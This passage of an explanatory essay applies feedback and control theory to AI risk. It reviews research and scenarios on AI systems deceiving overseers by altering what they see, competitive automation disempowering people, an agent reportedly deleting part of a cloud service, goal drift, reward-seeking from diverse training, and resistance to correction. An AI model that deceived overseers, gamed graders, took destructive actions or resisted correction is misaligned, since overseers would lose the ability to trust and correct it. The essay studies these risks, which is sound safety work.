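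That assumption can predict too much. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, an answer that a forecast from the stated aim alone would have got wrong. Still, a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, as Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations with Mythos 5 showed.

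Deception is the hardest behaviour to describe as regulation. A system that expects to be corrected if it misbehaves openly may behave well until correction is no longer possible. Anyone who judged it only by its record until then would be falsely reassured that it accepts correction. The goal-based account predicts the change, but it also fits a system that is simply well behaved, because the two systems have the same record up to that point.

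Deception aimed at preventing intervention can be described as cause-controlled regulation. The system senses what would lead its overseers to intervene and changes what they see so that they don't. Clark distinguishes this "capture" from trust, in which people intervene less because they have an accurate view of the system's conduct. A tester could give the overseers truthful records that the system cannot alter. If they then intervene more often, the system's own reports had been reducing interventions. Ordinary mistakes in the reports could have the same effect, but there is no obvious reason why such mistakes would become more favourable to the system as the facts get worse.

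## Can the danger lie in a process that no single AI system regulates?

People who discover that an AI system is deceiving its overseers can try to switch it off, but some dangerous behaviour may have no single source. If many companies rely on AI and each responds to what the others do, the economy could stay on a course that nobody chose, even if people shut down any one of the systems.

### Robust behaviour with no part in charge

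In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed the concept of an optimising system, which describes robust behaviour without separating an agent from its surroundings. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so when something pushes it off course. A growing tree is one of Flint's examples. It tends towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, still does if someone cuts off a branch, and can sprout a new trunk if someone fells it. No single part of the tree controls this, not even the DNA. Every cell has its own copy of the DNA, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and nutrients that the whole tree collects.

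This affects how the behaviour can be stopped. A robot carrying a vase across a room also forms an optimising system together with the room, but cutting one wire may stop it, whereas the tree has no equivalent part to cut.

Flint's definition is stricter in one way than that of Virgo and colleagues, which counts even a doorstop as a good regulator. Flint's excludes a bottle cap, for example. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but a drop that escapes does not return, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

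Readers asked what makes a target set small, and the answer depends on how an observer describes the system. Suppose an observer adds to the description of any system ten imaginary switches that turn themselves off at every step. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so the basin becomes 1,024 times as large, while the target set, with every switch off, stays the same size. Similarly, a metal bar's temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, so uniform temperature looks like a tiny target among all the possible patterns. But nearly all arrangements of the bar's atoms have a nearly uniform temperature, so if one counts arrangements instead, the target is almost everything. Observers are therefore as free to choose the description that makes a target set small as they are to choose a good set.

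### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) looks for robust behaviour of this kind in economies and wars. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping one person away.

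Critch's main example is a story about a "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies use it to build software that can manage staff.
2. Managers hand most of their work to the software. Companies that do not automate fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else.
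4. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. It is hard to bring a legal case against them, since consumers are getting plentiful cheap goods.
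6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business, so strict countries relax theirs or lose influence. Humanity dies out in every version. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, a control loop that favours faster production regardless of who provides it.

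The best candidate for the regulated variable is the gap between how the economy makes things and the fastest, cheapest way available. A new technique widens the gap. Companies that adopt it then take customers from those that do not, until the gap closes. The loop does not hold production at a fixed level, since production grows throughout the story.

Competition also compensates when a company drops out. Suppose ten automated companies each make 10 units of a product a day, and a government closes one of them. If nobody reacted, daily output would fall from 100 to 90. But the closed company's customers turn to the other nine, and if each of those makes one more unit, output falls only to 99. The market has cancelled 90 per cent of the disturbance, like a thermostat with K = 9, although no company was trying to keep the total at 100. The same robustness keeps a town supplied with bread when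 a bakery closes, but it is dangerous if the companies are doing harm and people try to stop them one at a time.

A rule that makes all ten companies cut output by 10 per cent works better, because no rival can fill the gap. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, alongside work on individual AI systems. The third version of the story suggests that a rule in one country may not be enough, since companies elsewhere can expand.

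### Would aligned companies behave like this?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the story depends on AI systems that fail their own companies' owners. A company whose AI did what the shareholders wanted would also automate and trade, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. If these ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that served its board would warn it of the coming disaster. On this view, the disaster results from the familiar failure to align each AI system with the people it works for.

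Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, and its decisions gradually get further from what the board would have chosen. Every board wishes that all companies would slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it. Christiano answered that an AI system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

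Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned", but there is also a factual disagreement about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thinks it loses very little. In one of his examples, the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income and a more generous owner reinvests 95 per cent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous owner's share has been multiplied by

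10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

Christiano's own rough figure was a fall of about half. Either way, the loss is small for so much growth.

Critch agrees that the long-run disadvantage is small but worries about an earlier period, in which small advantages add up before anyone steps in. If board meetings held one company's growth to 20 per cent a year while an equally large rival without them grew by 30 per cent, the first company would be less than half its rival's size after ten years. If the meetings reduced its growth only to 29 per cent, it would still be 93 per cent as big. The production web depends on a gap closer to ten percentage points than to one.

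The story also depends on companies quickly adopting the most efficient methods. One reviewer of Critch's essay, who otherwise praised it, doubted this because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Another participant in the discussion said that the United States and China could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders if everyone was about to die. If these critics were right, competition would still be a control loop, but a weaker one than the story requires.

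### When institutions stop needing people

The companies in Critch's story become much harder to stop once they no longer need human workers. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, also by Flint, starts from that change and assumes as little else as possible. Every powerful institution today relies on people. A court system needs them to serve a summons. Even a search engine, which answers queries automatically, depends on people who maintain its data centres and power supply.

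AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that don't need people. Their makers could then improve every part by trial and error, which they can't do with human minds. Flint infers that human power will grow over years or decades, at least for a while. This is concerning because humanity's growing power over the past few millennia has greatly increased existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

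Flint does not claim that people will lose power to AI, and accepts that some increases in human power reduce the risk. The argument is a good reason to investigate AI, but it applies to any technology that would quickly make humanity much more powerful, so it cannot be used to distinguish a dangerous AI system from a safe one. It also gives no guidance on what to look for, and identifies nothing that a tester could disturb.

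Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. Even a dictatorship needs police and soldiers who will follow orders, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue. This is negative feedback, because harming people weakens the institution that harms them.

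If AI does the work instead of citizens, the feedback from their earnings to government revenue weakens. Suppose a policy cuts citizens' earnings by 10 per cent. A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on those earnings loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If it gets only 5 per cent from them and the rest from taxes on AI companies, it loses 0.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

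In the thermostat equation, this would be a fall in K. The danger comes from the failure of a regulator that used to protect people, whereas the production web resists people's attempts to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect both problems. They think decision-makers who refuse to replace people with AI will lose out to those who accept it, even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions.

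For this to happen, voters would also have to lose their influence over governments. Retired people do little paid work, but governments often look after them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and write the laws, and that AI-run police could prevent effective protest. They also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. To detect such changes early, they suggest measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

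### Feedback that amplifies

Kulveit and colleagues also describe feedback that enlarges a change. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence policy, and the new policy makes them wealthier. Let x be their influence, a the fraction by which this loop increases it each year, and r the fraction that public resistance removes:

x(t+1) = (1 + a − r)·x(t).

If a is 10 per cent and nobody resists, influence doubles in just over seven years. If r is 5 per cent, it takes about 14 years, and if r is 12 per cent, influence shrinks.

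Small, early corrections are valuable against an amplifying loop but nearly useless against a strong regulator. If a is 10 per cent and there is no resistance, removing one unit of influence now leaves the companies with about two units less in seven years than they would have had, because the loop enlarges the correction too. A strong regulator would have cancelled most of the correction. The production web contains both kinds of feedback. Software that improves other software speeds up automation, while competition cancels attempts to hold back a single company.

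A war can start from amplification alone. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each with orders to retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The same thing happens if people make the final decision but trust the false alarm. The arrangement had no protection against false alarms. Its threats may still have deterred deliberate attacks for years, so an observer who looked only at that record would have judged it stable.

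Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only amplifying feedback and omit the negative feedback that would slow them down, which arises when people notice what is happening to their society, change their minds and organise. The criticism is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and checks between institutions, and argue that these may fail. But incentives alone do not determine whether a is larger than r.

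Public reaction could also amplify a disturbance. Jedlička gives the example of customers who believe that their bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause social upheaval before anyone builds such a system.

### How people can lose control without AI gaining it

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that a person or group needs four things to be in control, and that AI can interfere with each:

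| What people need | How AI can interfere |
|---|---|
| The ability to set goals and change them | A faulty AI agent disables the communications that a government or company board needs to make decisions. |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and acting | AI chooses what people see online and distorts their picture of the world, or people lose the skill of deciding for themselves. |
| Requisite variety, or enough responses to deal with disturbances | Courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check. |
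| Parts whose goals agree with those of the whole | An airline's chatbot gives customers discounts that company policy forbids. |

AI does not have to gain control in any of these cases. The programs that generate fake evidence do not run the courts, and the chatbot does not run the airline. Some of the examples have already happened. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours.

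The definition is broad enough to include minor failures, such as a broken thermostat. Chin and colleagues therefore ask who has lost control, and of which goal. In one of their examples, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five, so the crew could have lost control of four compartments and still kept control of the ship. Similarly, an office whose AI system mixes up some files may still do its job. The framework is less convincing where they cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to show that good decisions require a good model of the environment, because the theorem proves much less.

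This account depends on human goals but does not require attributing goals to AI, although Chin and colleagues allow that sufficiently goal-directed AI systems could set goals of their own. A flood of fake evidence counts as a loss of control because judges want to decide cases on genuine evidence. Human goals provide the good set, which an observer would otherwise have to choose. This works well for a person or a company with clear aims, but it is harder to apply to humanity as a whole. Some people might regard cheap goods from fully automated companies as what they wanted, while others might see the same economy as proof that humanity had lost control.

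## Do learned systems behave like regulators?

The designer of a thermostat decides what it measures, what it compares the reading with and how it corrects the difference. Developers of a language model don't make these decisions directly, but choose data and rewards. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. The trained model may hold something steady, but its developers did not specify what.

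### Three loops

At least three feedback loops operate around a language-model agent, and each corrects something different, so it is easy to credit the model with regulation that happens elsewhere.

| Loop | Measurement | Comparison | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Loss or reward on a batch of outputs | Right answers, or the scores of other outputs | The weights change |
| A single run | The results of the agent's actions | The instructions, if the agent makes the comparison | The agent acts differently |
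| The developer | Tests, complaints and sales | The company's plans and standards | The company retrains or replaces the model |

The training loop is the closest to a thermostat. Take a network with a single weight w whose best value is s, and let the loss be ½(w − s)². Each training step moves the weight down the slope of the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If y is the error w − s, then

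y(t+1) = (1 − η)·y(t).

This is the rule for a controller that measures its error once a minute, with η in place of k, and it becomes unstable when η is above 2 for the same reason. Real networks have much more complicated losses, but training towards right answers is still negative feedback.

That loop ends when training ends. The trained network need not contain s, the loss, or anything that compares the two. Suppose a network trained to run a heater learns which heater setting goes with each outdoor temperature. It can keep the room at 20 degrees without sensing the room's temperature and without the number 20 appearing in its weights. This is cause-controlled regulation, and it fails if someone leaves a window open.

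Reinforcement learning usually has no set point even during training, because more reward is always better. Designers can add one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes homeostatic regulation as a learning objective. In its simplest form, the agent should maximise

−E|c₀ + G|,

where G is the total that the agent collects and −c₀ is the set point. For an agent that needs 10 units of food, c₀ is −10, so collecting 15 units is as bad as collecting 5. An ordinary reward maximiser would prefer 15. But even this objective only describes what training rewards, and a network trained on it could still fail to hold the total near 10 in new surroundings.

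### Ashby's laws and language-model agents

During a run the weights stay fixed, so any regulation has to come from how the agent responds to what it reads. Wang and colleagues propose describing this in cybernetic terms. They pair six classical results, including feedback, requisite variety and homeostasis, with six principles for designing agents. Their equation for an agent is

c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t)),

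where c is the context (all the text that the model has in view), a is the action, and o is the result of the action. The model chooses each action from the context. On this mapping, the context is the state of the system, the model is the regulator and the results are the feedback.

The equation has no term for a set point. The instructions are part of the context, along with error messages, search results and the agent's own earlier actions. A language-model agent therefore receives its target and its disturbances through the same channel, so a disturbance can change the target as well as the agent's distance from it. With a thermostat, the weather can change the temperature of the room but not the setting on the dial.

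The mapping is most useful for describing failures. Wang and colleagues call it "feedback blindness" when an agent receives a result and then repeats its previous plan. A coding agent may run a test, see it fail and propose the same change again. An agent working in a command line may get an error code and go on to the next command. An automated researcher may summarise one paper after another without revising any hypothesis. In each case the agent's action does not depend on what it measured, so the loop is open.

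The paper suggests that a program around the model could block further edits until the agent has written down why the last test failed. Every 20 to 50 steps, the program could also put the original specification back into the context, with a list of what is finished, pending and broken. A simple monitor could count repeated actions, since the agent may not detect that it is repeating itself. These proposals are plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. They also move much of the regulation out of the model and into ordinary software, where somebody has written down the set point.

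Two parts of the mapping are weaker. Wang and colleagues require an agent to have at least as much variety as its environment, but an agent, like a human overseer, only has to match the differences that need a response. They also describe training from human feedback as a second regulator that governs the model, but the reward model has no effect on the agent after training unless the developer trains it again.

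### One target and two targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a very simple regulation task. At each step, the model received the current value of a variable and chose how much of a resource to consume. Consumption raised the value, and a random fluctuation then moved it up or down. A written reward was highest at the target of 100 and fell on either side. When the value was too high, the model only had to consume nothing and wait. Each model completed ten trials of 100 steps.

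With one variable, both models mostly kept it close to the target. With two independent variables, both often let one of them run far above its target after dozens of steps of sensible behaviour. These steps come from the most extreme run that they print, by GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Amount consumed for B | B minus its target | A minus its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 6 |
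| 35 | 35 | 418 | 6 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 2 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | −6 |

The model regulated A throughout, in the same answers in which it pushed B further and further away.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble a runaway optimiser, but the resemblance is limited because an optimiser of the reward would have stopped consuming. The run also doesn't look like a thermostat with its wires crossed, whose response would grow in proportion to the error. Between steps 35 and 99 the error in B became 26 times as large, but the amount consumed became only 9 times as large. On most steps the model consumed 5 more than on the step before. That fits another of their explanations, "self-imitation drift", in which a model continues the pattern of its recent actions instead of responding to the current value. This explanation does not cover why the pattern started.

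It is unclear how common these failures are, because the published tables show selected failures without overall rates. Some trials went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an essay by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, adds that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones might handle two variables easily. The experiments do establish that success with one variable is poor evidence of success with two, even when the two are unrelated.

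### Staying on task

Real tasks rarely come with a number to hold steady, so researchers have looked for "goal drift", a gradual departure from the instructions. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the agent manages a simulated investment fund. The deployer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agent then comes under pressure from news articles and stakeholder emails to pursue the other aim, though none of these contains an instruction to change.

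Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted to some degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plainly worded prompt to seek profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to keep emissions low. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost perfectly on task for more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also linked drift to the models' tendency to continue patterns, which grew as the context became longer.

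In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. When the fund is fully invested, a model's score is the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at about zero over 30 simulated quarters. By this result alone, the newer models were excellent regulators.

The researchers then gave each model a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 quarters, along with the transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

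A third experiment helps to explain the difference. Each model pursued profits for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. A thermostat that strongly resists disturbances also closely follows changes to its dial. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although neither had drifted under pressure. Consistency with the earlier transcript is therefore a better description of what these two models held steady than the assigned goal is. Giving a model a bad transcript separates these two variables, which the first test could not do because the models had started out correctly.

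In another version of the test, several models corrected only part of the error. They invested each new quarterly budget in the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Suppose an agent takes over a fund worth 40 quarterly budgets, all in the wrong stocks, and invests the next ten budgets correctly. Ignoring price changes, its drift score is still 40/50 = 0.8. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings.

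A different approach measures drift in the wording of a conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the word probabilities of three open-weight models with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. The gap, D, did not keep growing over conversations of up to about ten turns. They fitted the line

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

and took a negative b as a sign of a "restoring force" that pulls the conversation back towards an equilibrium at −a/b.

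The coefficient b can be negative without any such force. Suppose each value of D is the throw of a die. After a 6, the next throw is 2.5 lower on average, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher. The fitted b is −1 and the equilibrium is 3.5, even though no throw affects the next. The finding that drift stayed bounded is useful, but it does not show that the drift was regulated. Stronger evidence would be a test in which someone pushed the conversation off course once and it came back over the following turns.

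Reminders of the user's goal lowered the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6. But this correction came from outside the model, on a schedule the researchers had fixed in advance.

### Recovering in mid-answer

The best evidence of correction inside a single answer comes from experiments that disturb a model's internal activity. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to that activity while the model writes, which pulls its text towards a particular topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying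 down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the corrected answer still included a stray reference to the physics of light.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 trials, while four smaller models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials, so the restarts were a response to the disturbance.

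This is weak regulation. Unsteered answers scored around 90 out of 100, and the first attempts of the steered Llama-3.3-70B averaged 26, a loss of about 64 points. Even if every successful restart had raised the score from 0 to 100, the average gain over all answers would have been 3.8 points, or 6 per cent of the loss. In the thermostat equation, that would be an effective K of about 0.06. This estimate excludes any silent correction, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts that the model announced.

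They also tested whether the model restarts because it detects the interference itself or because it reads its own off-topic text. They copied the openings of steered answers into a fresh, unsteered run of the same model. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and succeeded in about 95 per cent of those. Under steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded in about half of those. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, which makes the restart a case of error-controlled regulation. The steering also weakens the correction, much as cold weather reduces the output of a heat pump.

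Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored the text's relevance while the steering continued. The score was 8.7 with no help, 30.4 when the text followed an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own restart. A run of relevant text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Setting 26 internal features associated with self-correction to zero cut successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, whereas removing random features did not reduce them. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happened without them.

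Developers also use steering to make models safer, and the same recovery could undo it because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

### What training leaves behind

An agent can effectively regulate something its developers never meant it to regulate. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Langosco and colleagues used in 2022 to study what they called goal misgeneralisation. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dealing competently with the obstacles on the way.

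In CoinRun's training levels, "distance to the coin" and "distance to the end of the level" were always the same, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The loss was low, and the training loop had no error left to correct. The agent kept reducing one of the two distances despite obstacles, so CoinRun is poor evidence against describing it as a regulator. It does show that the regulated variable cannot be read off from the reward. Mixing in even a small share of levels with the coin elsewhere made the agent less likely to head for the end of the level instead of the coin, because the training loop could then measure the difference between the two distances.

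Attempts to train a model's character run into a similar problem. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier work by Lu, Lindsey and others, which Pihlakas and colleagues quote, found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual helpful assistant persona. Emotional conversations and conversations about the model's own nature tended to move it away from that persona. The researchers concluded that training only loosely tethers a model to the persona. They could steady the model's behaviour by keeping its activity along that direction within a fixed range, and so built a regulator with explicit limits that training had not supplied.

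Varied training might produce sturdier behaviour, though not necessarily the behaviour that developers want. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, hypothesises that more diverse training favours reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get reward, over skills that earn reward without such reasoning. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training cover 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on one kind is reinforced in 10 rounds. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000, so it may win even if it was very rare at first. In the essay's model, enough diversity can make up for any given rarity, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

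In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints of o3 followed the grader more closely. It is also the best reason to expect training to produce regulators, because varied tasks act as disturbances, and a strategy that works across them keeps the score high despite those disturbances.

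Success across environments is not enough to identify reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere too. A model that is good at arithmetic would score well on many tasks even if its behaviour didn't track the grader, so testers would still need cases where satisfying the grader conflicts with something else.

The spread of a strategy during training is itself an amplifying loop. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* refers to "rich-get-richer dynamics". Suppose, for example, that each round of training multiplies the odds of using a successful strategy by 1.5. A strategy that starts at odds of 1 to 100 reaches even odds in about 12 rounds, and one that starts at 1 to 10,000 needs about 23. The first may take over before the second can compete, even if both would have earned the same reward. The reward can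 climb smoothly to the same level either way, but a small difference at the start determines which strategy the model ends up with.

### Do models spring back?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe trained models as elastic, which sounds like regulation of the weights. They argue that models tend to keep or return to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They compare datasets to springs joined end to end. A larger dataset is like a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force. Since pretraining uses far more text than safety training, further training should disturb the safety behaviour far more than the pretrained behaviour.

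In one experiment, researchers saved models at three stages of training, then trained the model from each stage on answers from another stage. Moving a model back to an earlier stage gave a lower loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Part of the gap may only mean that the answers of less trained models are easier to predict, because the forward and backward losses come from different texts.

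In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive text scored better at first, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

None of this involves the model acting on an error signal. The unsafe examples were the disturbance, and the model moved in the direction they pushed it. A regulator would have moved less or come back afterwards. If the researchers had stopped after the safe training, the weights would have stayed there indefinitely. Even a ball in a bowl rolls back when the push ends. The spring comparison describes how easily training undoes different behaviours, which matters a great deal to anyone who releases a model's weights,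 but it does not describe correction. The theorem behind it also assumes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas ordinary further training uses only the new data.

### Correction by the developer

Most of the steady behaviour that users see from a chatbot over months may come from its developer. If the chatbot starts flattering people, the company notices, retrains it and releases a new version. The company has then regulated the chatbot's behaviour, even though no copy of the model corrected anything. Someone who obtained the weights and ran the model alone would not get those corrections.

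Selection between versions can also match behaviour to what people reward without any version sensing the match. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage" of copies or successive versions of an agent, in which people keep the copies whose actions they reward. All the copies face the same situation at once, so having many of them does not spread the risk. Suppose that people reward carrying out the task in a share p of generations and reward something else, such as stopping to ask, in the rest. If only rewarded copies leave successors, a lineage in which a share f carry out the task has an average growth rate, apart from a constant, of

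p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. With p at 80 per cent, always carrying out the task is the best bet for a single copy in any one generation. But a lineage that always does so dies out the first time people reward asking. In the long run, the lineage that carries out the task 80 per cent of the time outgrows the others.

Selection here works like the random switches in Ashby's homeostat, which discarded settings until one kept the machine stable. This comparison may not fit a company that keeps a few versions and chooses among them for many reasons, but it shows how a population of models could track people's rewards over time while each copy followed a fixed rule.

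### Failures of degree and failures of kind

A stronger loop would reduce some of these failures but not others. Failure to recover from steering is largely the kind it would reduce. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. The model was already comparing its text with the question, and the instruction made it act on that comparison more often. Drift under pressure looks similar, since better models and clearer prompts have almost eliminated it in the simulated fund.

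Training can also make a model appear to correct itself more often without making the corrections more likely to work. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on example responses that contained an error, an admission of the error and a recovery. The model then restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. Phrases such as "wait, that's not right" are therefore weak evidence of regulation unless the tester also measures whether the answer improves.

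In a failure of kind, the system does not correct the variable at all, so making its responses stronger does not help. A more skilled CoinRun agent would only reach the wrong place more reliably. GPT-4o mini's growing consumption of B no longer depended on the reading of B, so a larger response would have moved B away from its target faster. Inherited drift is the same kind of failure when a model follows the earlier transcript, because following it more closely would make the old mistake more persistent. A more explicit prompt made GPT-5-mini follow the assigned goal consistently, but it made little or no difference for most of the other models.

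These are failures of particular systems at particular tasks. GPT-5.1 resisted the pressure, recovered from the bad transcript and changed course when the researchers rewrote its instructions, much as a good thermostat holds a temperature and adjusts when someone turns the dial. Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift could also be harder to correct, and that drift currently limits how long a deceptive agent could stick to a plan. As models get better at staying on task, it will matter more whether they still change course when their instructions change.
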